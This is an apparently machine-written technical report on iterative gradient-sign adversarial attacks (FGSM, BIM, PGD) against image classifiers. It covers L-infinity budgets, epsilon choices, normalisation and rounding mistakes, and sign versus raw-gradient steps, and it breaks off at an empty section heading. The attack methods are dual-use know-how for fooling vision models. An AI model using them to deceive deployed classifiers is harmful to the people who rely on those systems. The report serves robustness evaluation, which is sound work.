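# Iterative gradient-sign attacks on image classifiers under an L-infinity budget

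## The attack, its budget and the terms needed to follow it

An iterative gradient-sign attack is a way to make an image classifier mislabel an image. The attacker starts from an image that the classifier labels correctly and moves every pixel value up or down by the same small amount, choosing each direction to increase the classifier's error. The attacker then repeats the step, keeping every pixel value within a fixed distance of its original value. To a person, the result usually looks like the original with at most faint noise.

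*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) contains the best-known demonstration of a gradient-sign attack. GoogLeNet, a large image classifier, classified a photograph of a panda as a gibbon after each pixel value changed by no more than the smallest step an 8-bit image can store. The paper's fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one step of the full permitted size. *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) replaced the single step with many small ones, a procedure it calls the basic iterative method (BIM). *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) calls the same loop, usually started at a random point near the image, projected gradient descent (PGD).

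Some people run these attacks because they worry about a real adversary. Others want to know how a model behaves in the worst case, which random testing rarely reveals. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, point out that a million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of exposing a fault that occurs once in a billion trials. Still others use the attacks to measure how far machine vision is from human vision.

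### From pixels to a loss

A computer stores an image as a list of numbers. A greyscale image of h by w pixels has hw numbers, and a colour image has 3hw, because each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. Image files usually store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, while research papers often divide by 255 so that the values lie between 0 and 1. Either way, the image is a vector x with n entries, which this report calls pixel values. For Inception v3, a classifier that several of the experiments below attack, n is 299 × 299 × 3, or 268,203.

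A neural network turns x into one score for each class. These scores are the logits, which Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, write as z = Z(x). The softmax function converts them into probabilities that add up to 1:

p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The predicted label is the class with the largest probability, which is also the class with the largest logit. The cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the true class y:

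J(x, y) = −log p_y = log Σ_j exp(z_j) − z_y

Suppose a network has three classes, cat, dog and ship, and a picture of a cat produces the logits 4, 2 and 1. The probabilities are 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, and the loss is 0.17. If an attacker alters the picture so that the logits become 2.5, 3 and 1, the probability of "cat" falls to 0.35, the loss rises to 1.05, and the network classifies the picture as a dog.

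Raising the loss does not always change the predicted label. With natural logarithms, a loss below log 2 (about 0.69) means that the true class has more than half the probability, so the label is right. A loss above log K, where K is the number of classes, means that some other class has a larger probability than the true one, so the label is wrong. Between those two values the label could be right or wrong, so the attacker has to check it directly.

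To raise the loss, the attacker needs to know how it changes with each pixel value. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input, written ∇_x J, is a vector of n slopes, one for each pixel value. For a small change to one pixel value, the loss changes by about the slope times that change, so if the slope is 0.5, raising the pixel value by 0.01 raises the loss by about 0.005. Training uses the gradient with respect to the network's weights, whereas an attacker holds the weights fixed and differentiates with respect to the image.

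One forward pass and one backward pass give all n slopes. The forward pass evaluates the network layer by layer, up to the loss, and keeps the intermediate results. The backward pass (backpropagation) applies the chain rule from the loss back through each layer to the pixels. Estimating the same slopes by changing one pixel value at a time would take 268,204 forward passes on an Inception image. This saving makes it practical to repeat the gradient step many times.

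### What the attacker knows and wants

An adversarial image x′ is one that the classifier mislabels even though it is close to an image x that the classifier labels correctly. Papers use the term differently, so readers should check which definition a reported success rate uses. Carlini and colleagues note that some papers drop the condition that the classifier got the original right. Kurakin and colleagues call every image their attack produces "adversarial", whether or not it fools the network. Success rates also depend on which images are included in the denominator. If a classifier is right on only 80% of clean images, an evaluator who counts the other 20% as successes credits the attack with errors it did not cause.

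Iterative gradient-sign attacks are white-box attacks, in which the attacker knows the model's architecture and weights and can compute its gradients. A black-box attacker can at most send images to the model and read its answers. White-box access is the usual assumption because a defence should not depend on its design staying secret, a rule known in cryptography as Kerckhoffs' principle. Carlini and colleagues write that robustness to white-box attackers implies robustness to black-box ones, but the reverse does not hold.

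An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier outputs any wrong label, while a targeted attack succeeds only if it outputs a particular class t that the attacker has picked. Kurakin and colleagues found that an untargeted attack on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, can end with one breed of sled dog mistaken for another, so they also targeted the class to which the network assigned the lowest probability. This gives errors such as a dog labelled as an aeroplane. Targets also differ in difficulty, so a targeted success rate is hard to interpret without knowing how the targets were chosen. For this reason, Carlini and Wagner report separate results for random, easiest and hardest targets.

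### Three measures of distance

"Close to x" needs a number. Most of the literature uses one of three distances:

- L0 is the number of pixel values that differ.
- L2 is the ordinary Euclidean distance, the square root of Σ_i (x_i − x′_i)².
- L-infinity is the largest single difference, max_i |x_i − x′_i|.

Take a grey image of four pixels with the values (40, 120, 200, 90) and two altered versions of it.

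| Altered image | L0 | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| (48, 112, 208, 82) | 4 | 16 | 8 |
| (40, 136, 200, 90) | 1 | 16 | 16 |

The two versions are equally far from the original in L2. The version with one altered pixel, (40, 136, 200, 90), is closer in L0 but farther in L-infinity. An attacker with an L-infinity budget of 8 may therefore use (48, 112, 208, 82) but not the single-pixel version. Rescaling pixel values to the 0 to 1 range divides the L2 and L-infinity distances by 255 and leaves the L0 distance unchanged.

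An L-infinity budget, written epsilon or ε, limits how much each pixel value can change, but not how many values change. The attacker can change every value by the full ε, which gives an L2 distance of ε√n, where n is the number of pixel values. For an Inception image and a budget of 8/255, this distance is about 16.2 on the 0 to 1 scale, while changing a single value from black to white gives a distance of 1. Budgets in different norms therefore cannot be compared by their numbers alone.

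When measuring L0, Carlini and Wagner count a colour pixel once however many of its three values change, whereas in an earlier L0 attack each colour channel counted separately.

### Two problems that share a name

Papers call two different optimisation problems "finding an adversarial example". The fixed-budget problem, which Mądry and colleagues treat as the core of the subject, asks for the worst image within a given distance:

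maximise J(x + δ, y) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε and 0 ≤ x_i + δ_i ≤ 1 for every i

Here δ is the change to the image. The minimum-distortion problem asks for the nearest image that the classifier gets wrong, under some distance D:

minimise D(x, x + δ) over δ, subject to label(x + δ) ≠ y and 0 ≤ x_i + δ_i ≤ 1 for every i

For a targeted attack, the condition becomes label(x + δ) = t, where t is the target class. Carlini and Wagner solved this version of the problem when they tested defensive distillation, a 2015 defence that trains a network on another network's softened probabilities.

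FGSM, BIM and PGD all address the fixed-budget problem. Their objective does not reward stopping early or keeping the perturbation small, and they typically push many pixel values to the edge of the budget. The natural result to report is the classifier's accuracy at a stated epsilon. A minimum-distortion attack with no upper limit on distance should always succeed eventually, if only by turning the picture into an instance of another class, so its success rate is uninformative. Carlini and colleagues recommend reporting the mean or median distance instead.

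An evaluator can run a minimum-distortion attack once and get success rates for many budgets. The attack gives one distance per image, and the success rate at any epsilon is the fraction of images whose distance is at most epsilon. With a fixed-budget attack, the evaluator has to rerun it for each epsilon or run it inside a binary search for each image.

For a large network, neither problem can be solved exactly in a practical amount of computing time. An attack looks for a bad image but may not find the worst or the nearest one. Its failure on a given image is so weaker evidence of robustness than its success is of vulnerability, which limits how far anyone can trust robust accuracy (the share of test images still labelled correctly after the attack).

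### Setting epsilon

The original case for L-infinity was based on how images are stored. An 8-bit image discards all detail finer than 1/255 of the brightness range, so Goodfellow and colleagues argued that a classifier should not respond when every pixel value changes by less than that. The argument is sound, but it only supports a budget of about one grey level. Even within that budget, Carlini and Wagner made Inception v3 misclassify images by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel. Researchers commonly use budgets many times larger, which they justify by how the altered images look.

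Kurakin and colleagues set the precedent for ImageNet budgets by attacking Inception v3 on all 50,000 validation images, with epsilon from 2 to 128 on the 0 to 255 scale. FGSM halved top-1 accuracy even at the smallest budgets. Accuracy then stayed roughly level up to 32 and fell almost to zero at 128, but by then the noise had made the images unrecognizable to people too. BIM fooled the network with much finer changes, and raising the budget above about 48 did not make it more effective. For the rest of their experiments they kept epsilon to 16 or less, because viewers would see such a change as slight noise, if they noticed it at all, and the attacks already fooled the network often enough within that limit.

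For MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues used a budget of 0.25 on the 0 to 1 scale. They reasoned that because the pixels are nearly binary, ink or no ink, a classifier should tolerate changes within a range of width 0.5, and people can read the altered digits without difficulty. Mądry and colleagues used 0.3 for MNIST and 8 on the 0 to 255 scale for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. They did not derive either number, but later work adopted both, largely so that results could be compared.

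| Dataset | Epsilon, 0 to 1 scale | Epsilon, 0 to 255 scale | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 76.5 | Mądry and colleagues, after 0.25 in Goodfellow and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 8 | Mądry and colleagues |
| ImageNet | 0.063 | 16 | Kurakin and colleagues |

*The Efficacy of SHIELD under Different Threat Models* (2019) still gives 16 as the strength that leading ImageNet defences of the time were tested against. A budget of 4/255 is also common on ImageNet today. The CIFAR-10 budget is still 8/255, which Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) used for both training and testing in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. Work on models that take both images and text has not settled on one value. In *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models*, Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos (2025) ran PGD against two such models and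 cited earlier attacks with budgets from 1/255 to 64/255.

Someone attacking a published defence has to stay within its stated budget. An attack that succeeds only by exceeding that budget may be worth knowing about, but it does not refute the defence's claim of robustness.

The budget is also only meaningful below 0.5 on the 0 to 1 scale, because at 0.5 an attacker can turn any image into a uniform grey rectangle, and no classifier can beat guessing on that. Mądry and colleagues cite a paper that reported 70% accuracy at a budget of 0.7. That accuracy is impossible against a competent attack, and they take it as a sign that testing with FGSM alone is unreliable.

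Results for a single epsilon can be misleading, even if it is well chosen. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (2020) found 22 papers on the subject at three leading conferences, 12 of which gave results for only one budget. It also showed that the ranking of two models can change when epsilon is slightly larger or smaller. It recommends choosing the budget to suit the dataset and plotting accuracy over a range of epsilon values.

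### Normalised inputs and fractional pixels

An otherwise correct attack can have the wrong budget if the attacker applies epsilon to inputs on a different scale. Most networks receive rescaled pixel values rather than values between 0 and 1, and there is no standard rescaling. *Taking Care of The Discretization Problem* (Bu, Duan and colleagues, 2019) lists three rules in common software for a pixel value i: i/255 − 0.5, 2i/255 − 1, and i minus the mean of the training images. One grey level becomes 1/255, 2/255 and 1 respectively. If an attacker applies an epsilon of 8/255 directly to the rescaled input, the real budget is the intended 8 grey levels under the first rule, 4 under the second, and 0.03 under the third, which is so small that rounding removes it when the image is saved.

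Many pipelines also divide by a standard deviation σ, so that the network receives u = (x − μ)/σ. A budget of ε on x is then a budget of ε/σ on u, and the valid range runs from −μ/σ to (1 − μ)/σ. With σ = 0.25, forgetting to divide ε by σ cuts a budget of 8 grey levels to 2. The attack is then too weak, and the model looks more robust than it is. The safest remedy is to treat the normalisation as the first layer of the network, so that the attacker works on x throughout and the chain rule includes the factor of 1/σ in the gradient.

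Budgets in older papers also depend on how the images were scaled. The 0.007 that Goodfellow and colleagues report for their panda image is one grey level after GoogLeNet's conversion, whereas one grey level is 0.0039 on a 0 to 1 scale. Their CIFAR-10 budget of 0.1 applies to preprocessed images with a standard deviation of roughly 0.5, so it isn't directly comparable to 8/255.

The other mistake is to forget that image files store whole numbers. An attack produces values such as 131.4, which PNG, JPEG and BMP files normally cannot store (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024, *DMS*). Rounding to 131 may undo the attack. Bu and colleagues ran 20 published tools with their default settings and found that rounding lowered the success rate of 14. Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack fell from 100% to 10% on 100 ImageNet images, while BIM stayed at 100%. FGSM on MNIST fell only from 98.61% to 98.58%.

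Rounding can undo a minimum-distortion attack because the attack stops just past the point where the label changes, and a shift of half a grey level can change the label back. BIM in its original form changes each pixel value by exactly one grey level at a time, so its results need no rounding. When Bu and colleagues ran BIM in a software package that afterwards searches for the closest successful image between the result and the original, the loss from rounding rose from zero to 90%. The drop to 10% should not count against the L2 method itself, since Carlini and Wagner had described a search that repairs the image after rounding by adjusting one pixel value at a time, and they included rounding in their own reported figures.

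The precautions take little effort for a sign attack. The attacker should choose an epsilon that is a whole number of grey levels and round the final image before classifying it. The MNIST budget of 0.3 equals 76.5 grey levels, so a value at the edge can round to 77, outside the budget. Bu and colleagues used 76/255 instead, and FGSM's small loss disappeared. PGD needs the rounding check even with a whole-number epsilon, because its random starting point is generally fractional.

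### Does the budget match what people see?

A small epsilon does not guarantee that people will miss the change, or even that the picture will still show the same thing, though these are the usual reasons for choosing one. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) gives the plainest example of the mismatch between pixel change and perception: a slight shift or rotation is almost invisible to people, yet it changes many pixel values by a lot.

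Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019) tested whether L-infinity distance matches human perception in *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*. Participants looked at a photograph of a panda, a macaw or a cat and pressed a key to strengthen a change until they could just see it. The researchers recruited 68 people and kept the 42 who passed all the attention checks. If L-infinity distance matched perception, the threshold would be the same for every pattern of change, but the median threshold on the cat was 35 grey levels for a rectangle of 8 by 12 pixels and 12 for a square of 101 by 101.

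A second comparison is evidence against the whole family of distances. Sen and colleagues changed 288 red values either at random places or around the cat's eyes, and the median thresholds were 62 and 37 respectively. Both patterns alter the same number of values by the same amount, so their thresholds should be equal under L0, L2, L-infinity or any other distance in the family. The experiment used only three photographs, and participants could flip back to the original, which a real inspector may be unable to do. Still, the differences are large, and a threshold of 12 is below the ImageNet budget of 16.

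*Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification* (2019), a viewing experiment with attacked images, also found these distances unsuitable for measuring visible distortion. *The Efficacy of SHIELD under Different Threat Models* shows two attacked photographs with the same L-infinity distance of 16, one of which has plainly visible noise. In *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* (2019), users' preference for BIM images dropped from 0.497 to 0.332 when the budget grew to 0.34, while large changes of colour or texture reduced it much less. LPIPS, a distance computed from the internal activations of a trained network, is a better measure of visible distortion. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) reports a correlation of 0.94 between LPIPS and people's judgements.

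Carlini and colleagues accept most of this criticism and call the threat model "highly limited", but they defend it on other grounds. An L-infinity budget is exact, so other people can test a claim made under it and show if it is wrong. A model that fails under small bounded changes will also almost certainly fail against an attacker with fewer restrictions, though passing the test doesn't guarantee that it will withstand one. On this view, robustness within the budget is a minimum requirement for a model, and the budget need not describe human vision.

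A misclassified attacked image is the model's mistake only if the image still fits its original label. Bartoldson and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255. Their best model kept 74% accuracy under AutoAttack (a standard set of four attacks, some of them variants of PGD), and they showed people the images it misclassified. From this small study, they estimate that people would label only about 90% of the attacked test set correctly, because the remaining images no longer fit their original labels. This matters little for an ordinary network, which fails on far more than 10% of the images. For a strongly defended network, an evaluator should look at the failures before counting them all as the model's mistakes.

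## Computing one step from the sign of the gradient

An L-infinity budget limits the attacker to images in a box centred on the original, and the attacker wants the one with the highest loss. Checking every image is infeasible, since the box around an Inception image has 2^268,203 corners alone. But if the loss is linear in the pixel values across the box, a single gradient is enough to find the corner with the highest loss.

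### The best step for each kind of budget

Write g for the gradient ∇_x J(x, y). For a small change δ, the loss is approximately

J(x + δ, y) ≈ J(x, y) + Σ_i g_i δ_i

The first term is fixed, so the attacker maximises the sum, which is the inner product of g and δ, while keeping every |δ_i| at or below ε. Each δ_i appears in one term of the sum and in one constraint, so the attacker can choose it without regard to the others. Where the slope g_i is positive, the best choice is +ε, and where it is negative, the best choice is −ε. Either way, that pixel value adds ε|g_i| to the loss. Putting all n choices together gives the sign step:

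δ = ε · sign(g), with a gain of ε Σ_i |g_i| = ε‖g‖₁

Here ‖g‖₁, the L1 norm, is the sum of the absolute values of the slopes. If a slope is exactly zero, the choice makes no difference, and that pixel value is usually left unchanged. FGSM applies this step once, x′ = x + ε · sign(∇_x J(x, y)). Carlini and Wagner point out that its designers put speed first. For a targeted attack, the attacker computes the loss for the target class t and moves in the opposite direction, to x − ε · sign(∇_x J(x, t)).

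The derivation still holds when pixel values must stay in the valid range. A black pixel cannot get darker, so the interval for its δ_i is shorter on one side, but the best choice is still an endpoint of that interval. Clipping the sign step to the valid range gives this endpoint.

Under an L2 budget r, changes to different pixels can no longer be chosen independently, because a large change to one leaves less of the budget for the others. The inner product of the gradient g and the change δ equals ‖g‖₂‖δ‖₂ cos θ, where θ is the angle between them. It is largest when δ points in the same direction as g and uses the whole budget, so the best step is the gradient rescaled to length r, δ = r · g/‖g‖₂, with a gain of r‖g‖₂.

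An L0 budget of k allows the attacker to change k pixel values by any amount that keeps them valid. On the 0 to 1 scale, changing pixel value i can raise the linear estimate by at most g_i(1 − x_i) if its slope is positive and |g_i|x_i if its slope is negative. The attacker ranks the pixel values by this amount and changes the top k. If all of them can change by the same amount, these are the k with the steepest slopes. A single pixel value may then change by the whole brightness range, and the linear estimate is much less reliable for a change that large than for one of a few grey levels.

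Lyu, Huang and Liang (2015), in *A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples*, derived one formula for every Lp budget with p greater than 1:

δ_i = ε · sign(g_i) · (|g_i| / ‖g‖_q)^(1/(p−1)), where 1/p + 1/q = 1

As p goes to infinity, the exponent goes to zero and the formula becomes the sign step. At p = 2, the formula gives the normalised gradient. As p approaches 1, the exponent grows without limit, and the whole budget goes to the pixel value with the steepest slope. The gain is ε‖g‖_q in every case. The sign and normalised-gradient steps are still standard. *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (2026), for example, runs PGD with the sign for L-infinity and the normalised gradient for L2.

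### A four-pixel example

Suppose an image has four pixel values, the gradient is (0.8, −0.3, 0.1, −0.02), and ε is 0.1. The table compares four steps, assuming no pixel value reaches the edge of the valid range.

| Step | Change to the pixel values | Largest change | L2 length | Predicted gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign step | (0.1, −0.1, 0.1, −0.1) | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.122 |
| Gradient direction, same largest change | (0.1, −0.0375, 0.0125, −0.0025) | 0.1 | 0.108 | 0.093 |
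| Steepest pixel value only | (0.1, 0, 0, 0) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.080 |
| Gradient direction, same L2 length | (0.186, −0.070, 0.023, −0.005) | 0.186 | 0.2 | 0.172 |

The sign step gains the most within the L-infinity budget. The gradient direction gains less because it uses the full budget on one pixel value and only part of it on the other three. If the limit is instead an L2 length of 0.2, the gradient direction gains 0.172 and the sign step still gains 0.122. The larger gain requires changing the first pixel value by 0.186, which exceeds the L-infinity budget. The sign step is therefore the best step only for an L-infinity budget, and an evaluator who uses it under an L2 budget runs a weaker attack than necessary.

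### Why many tiny changes add up

In the example, one slope dominates, so changing that pixel value alone achieves two thirds of the sign step's gain. If n slopes are all equal, changing one pixel value achieves 1/n of the gain. Goodfellow and colleagues based their explanation of adversarial examples on this difference between changing one value and changing all of them. They start with a linear score w · x, where w is a vector of n weights. The change ε · sign(w) raises the score by ε‖w‖₁, which equals εmn, where m is the average absolute weight. The effect on the score therefore grows in proportion to n, while the L-infinity size of the change stays at ε.

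With n = 268,203, an average weight of 0.001 and a budget of one grey level, changing one typical pixel value moves the score by about 0.000004. Changing all of them, each in the right direction, moves it by 1.05. If the score is the gap between two logits, that is enough to reverse a gap of 1. If the directions are random, most of the contributions cancel, and the score typically moves by only about 0.002 for weights of similar size.

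Goodfellow and colleagues tested how much the direction of the perturbation matters by training networks on digits altered in different ways. A network trained on digits with a random +ε or −ε added to each pixel misclassified 86.2% of FGSM images, compared with 17.9% for a network trained on FGSM images.

The argument is incomplete because the effect grows with the number of pixel values n only if the average weight m stays about the same for larger images. If m halved whenever n doubled, the product mn would stay constant. High dimension therefore makes large effects possible, but experiments are needed to show whether they occur in trained networks.

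The 2014 experiments found large effects in several kinds of model. The CIFAR-10 budget in the table is on the preprocessed scale.

| Model | Dataset | Epsilon | Error under FGSM | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax classifier with no hidden layer | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |
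| RBF network | MNIST | 0.25 | 55.4% | 1.2% |

A maxout unit outputs the largest of several linear functions of its inputs, so maxout networks are close to linear over short distances. They made most of their mistakes with high confidence. Averaging twelve maxout networks did not help much, as the ensemble had an error rate of 91.1% when the attack targeted all of it.

The RBF (radial basis function) network is far from linear because its units respond strongly only near a stored centre. It still misclassified many adversarial images, but its confidence in those mistakes averaged 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on clean images. This fits the view that linearity causes confident errors, but it is weak evidence by itself because the network was small, generalised poorly, and differed from the other models in more than linearity.

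### The case where the step is exact

For logistic regression, FGSM finds the image in the box with the highest loss. The model predicts +1 or −1 from the sign of w · x + b, and its loss on an image with correct label y is log(1 + exp(−y(w · x + b))). This loss rises as y(w · x + b) falls, so the attacker needs to make y(w · x + b) as small as possible. Because this quantity is linear in x, FGSM's step, −εy · sign(w), lowers it by ε‖w‖₁, the most the budget allows.

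The loss is curved even for logistic regression, so the actual increase differs from the predicted ε‖g‖₁. The sign step is still the best one because it uses only the signs of the slopes, and these are the same everywhere in the box. For any model, if no slope changes sign inside the box, the loss rises steadily towards one corner, and the sign step goes to that corner.

Goodfellow and colleagues tested this on a logistic regression model that classifies digits as threes or sevens. Its error rate was 1.6% on clean digits and 99% on digits attacked with a budget of 0.25.

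With three or more classes, FGSM is no longer guaranteed to be exact, even if every logit is linear in the pixel values. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss is Σ_j p_j w_j − w_y, where w_j is the weight vector of class j. The probabilities p_j change as the image changes, so the signs of the gradient can change too. The attacker can avoid this by targeting one wrong class j at a time with ε · sign(w_j − w_y), which is the best step for making logit j exceed logit y.

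### Where the linear estimate breaks down

Many image networks use ReLU units, which output max(0, u) for an input u. In a network that combines these only with linear layers, the logits are exactly linear in the pixel values until a unit switches on or off. Each switch changes the gradient, and a step across the whole box may cause many switches.

Goodfellow and colleagues plotted the ten logits of a maxout network as they moved one MNIST image along the sign direction. The logits followed long straight segments, and the wrong labels were stable over a wide range of ε. The plot covers only one image and one direction, on a network with no defence.

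Mądry and colleagues searched the box much more thoroughly by taking repeated small steps from many starting points. They found that for small budgets, the loss is often close enough to linear for FGSM to do about as well as the repeated steps. As the perturbations grew, their correlation with the gradient weakened. Some successful perturbations even had a negative inner product with the gradient at the original image, so the linear estimate predicts a lower loss for images that fool the network.

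They also compared FGSM with an attack that takes 20 smaller sign steps, using a CIFAR-10 network trained to resist attacks. With a budget of 8 grey levels, the network's accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM and 45.8% under the 20-step attack. An evaluator who used only FGSM would have overstated the network's robust accuracy by at least ten percentage points.

The linear estimate is inaccurate partly because the sign step is long. For a smooth loss, the leading error in the estimate is ½ δᵀHδ, where H is the matrix of second derivatives. The predicted gain grows in proportion to ε, but this error grows with ε², so halving the budget halves the gain and quarters the error. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, point out that the sign step has the greatest L2 length the budget allows, ε√n, which makes the linear estimate worse.

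One experiment varied the step length used to make FGSM images for training CIFAR-10 networks. With the full step of 8/255, the networks reached 36.35% accuracy under a strong iterative attack. Shortening the training step to 7/255 raised this to 45.35%, with the test budget still at 8/255.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion measure the linearity of the loss with gradient alignment, the average cosine between the gradient at the original image and the gradient at a random point in the box. It equals 1 if the loss is linear and is close to 0 if the two gradients are nearly perpendicular. In one network trained with FGSM, alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within a single pass through the training data. At the same time, accuracy under FGSM rose from 43.5% to 86.7% while accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to zero, so FGSM accuracy alone was a misleading measure of the network's robustness.

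Even slight nonlinearity can cause this. Andriushchenko and Flammarion saw the same collapse in a network with one convolutional layer and four filters. One filter had become an edge detector that amplifies fine noise. When they set that filter to zero, alignment recovered from 0.08 to 0.71.

An evaluator can check the linear estimate on any image by comparing the predicted change with the measured one. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation*, do this for the gap between the true-class logit and the highest other logit. They define the one-step shortfall as the fraction of the predicted drop that the step fails to achieve. If the linear estimate predicts a drop of 0.122 in the gap and the step achieves 0.09, the shortfall is 26%.

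A large shortfall does not indicate robustness. Huang and colleagues took images on which a 10-step L2 attack achieved roughly the drop that the linear estimate predicted. Of the images where the first step achieved most of that drop, 91.7% survived a 200-step attack, compared with 33.3% of those where the first step fell well short and later steps made up the difference.

### What the sign throws away

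The sign step moves a pixel value with a slope of 0.8 exactly as far as one with a slope of 0.00000001. Han, Liu and colleagues (2023) give this example in *Sampling-based Fast Gradient Rescaling Method for Highly Transferable Adversarial Attacks* and argue that (1, 0) would represent the gradient better than the sign vector (1, 1). The survey *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025) describes several attacks motivated by the same criticism, that the sign discards the size of each slope.

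Cheng, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Gradient Non-sign Methods*, measure the loss of information by the angle θ between the sign step and the gradient:

cos θ = ‖g‖₁ / (√n ‖g‖₂)

In the four-pixel example, the cosine of the angle between sign(g) and the gradient is 0.71, which gives an angle of about 45 degrees. If the slopes followed a normal distribution with mean zero, the cosine would be about 0.80 and the angle about 37 degrees. Cheng and colleagues replace sign(g) with the gradient scaled to the same L2 length. They show that this step gains at least as much as the sign step to first order, as long as no pixel value reaches the edge of the budget.

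That condition is the weak point of the argument, because the linear estimate puts the best image at the edge of the L-infinity budget. In the four-pixel example, the rescaled gradient is (0.186, −0.070, 0.023, −0.005). Clipping it to the budget reduces the first entry to 0.1 and the gain to 0.103, which is less than the sign step's 0.122. Taking ten small steps and clipping after each gives the same image if the gradient stays constant. The last pixel value would take about 215 such steps to reach the edge.

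So if the loss is linear, the attacker loses nothing by discarding the sizes of the gradient's entries. Any reason to keep them must come from how real attacks differ from the linear case. One difference is that the loss may be curved. Moving thousands of pixel values with negligible slopes then lengthens the step, which makes the linear approximation less accurate, for almost no gain. This can also matter in training, and *ZeroGrad* (2021) proposes setting tiny input gradients to zero so that FGSM training does not collapse. The other difference is that the attacker may compute the image on one model and use it against another. A slope close to zero on the first model may well have the opposite sign on the second, and a full-sized move in that pixel value can then weaken the attack.

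The experiments mostly support the transfer argument. The table gives one typical comparison from each of three papers, all on ImageNet classifiers, with success rates for the sign version first and the replacement second.

| Source | Replacement for the sign | Success on the attacked model | Success on another model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Gradient rescaled to the sign step's length | 100% → 100% | 29.4% → 41.9% |
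| Han and colleagues | Compressed slopes, averaged over nearby points | 100% → 100% | 44.3% → 82.0% |
| Yang and colleagues | Raw gradient with an unclipped running total | 99.97% → 99.30% | 54.5% → 59.4% |

Cheng and colleagues ran ten steps with a budget of 16 grey levels. Their untargeted attacks already fooled the model under attack on nearly every image, which left little room for improvement on that model. A second variant raised the transfer rate in the table further, to 48.7%. It chooses the scale so that the pixel value with the 120,000th smallest slope moves by exactly one normal step. They chose the number 120,000 by measuring success on the same models they then used as transfer targets, so the variant's extra advantage may come partly from tuning. When they added momentum, which carries earlier gradients into each new step, the simple rescaling brought almost no improvement on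 ordinary networks.

Han and colleagues report a larger gain, but not all of it comes from dropping the sign. Their method takes the logarithm of each slope, standardises the results and squeezes them into a fixed range. With their scale factor set to 2, the four-pixel gradient becomes about (1.55, −1.25, 0.86, −0.38), so small slopes still produce sizeable moves. The method also averages the gradient over several points near the image at every step, which the sign version in the table does not.

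*Rethinking PGD Attack* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) made the most careful test of white-box attacks. It compared three versions, with seven steps each, on 19 combinations of defended model and budget. Removing the sign from PGD made the attack weaker in 15 of the 19. The researchers attribute this to PGD clipping the perturbation after each step, which erases most of the information about size, and to many pixel values with small slopes hardly moving without the sign. On one CIFAR-10 network, 86.9% of pixel values ended at the edge of the budget with the sign and 59.1% without it.

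Raw gradient descent, the method Yang and colleagues propose, keeps a running total that may exceed the budget and clips only the copy it feeds to the network. It matched or beat the sign version in all 19 cases, but the largest improvement was 1.15 percentage points of robust accuracy, and most were below half a point. The gap shrank as the number of steps grew. When they put two of their steps at the start of a 100-step attack from AutoAttack, robust accuracy fell by at most 0.33 points.

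Their transfer results vary more than the table shows. With a budget of 8/255, raw gradient descent raised success by about 13 to 14 points against ordinary CIFAR-10 networks, but by around one point against defended ones. Raw gradients with ordinary clipping transferred much worse than the sign between ordinary networks, with success on the second ImageNet model falling from 54.5% to 24.3%. Keeping the sizes of the slopes is therefore not enough by itself to improve transfer. Cheng and colleagues also clip after each step, but they first rescale every gradient to a fixed length, which may explain why their version transfers better.

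Other experiments provide some evidence of white-box gains. In targeted attacks on three networks at once, which are harder, Cheng and colleagues improved one attack by an average of 3.7 points with simple rescaling and 6.8 with the tuned variant. *Adaptive Perturbation for Adversarial Attack* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) reports improvements in both white-box and transfer attacks from multiplying the raw gradient by a scaling factor that a separately trained network sets for each image and step.

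Another objection is that sign steps can fail to converge. Tao, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix*, show that a sign step of size α is an ordinary gradient step in which pixel value i has its own step size, α/|g_i|. The steps therefore do not shrink with the gradient, so the attack can jump back and forth across a maximum inside the box. Tao and colleagues instead set the step sizes from accumulated gradients and prove that their method converges on convex problems. The proof does not cover attacks on deep networks, whose loss is not convex in the pixel values, and the reported improvements are again mainly in transfer.

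For an attacker with access to the model, using the sign also "makes the choice of the step size simpler", which is why Mądry and colleagues chose it. Multiplying every slope by the same positive number leaves the sign step unchanged, so one step size suits images whose gradients differ greatly in size. This fails only if the slopes are so small that the computer rounds them to zero, as can happen on a defensively distilled network. Yang and colleagues needed only seven candidate step sizes for the sign version, from 0.2ε to 2ε, whereas their search for the raw gradient ran from 1 to more than 10,000.

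## Repeating the step inside the budget

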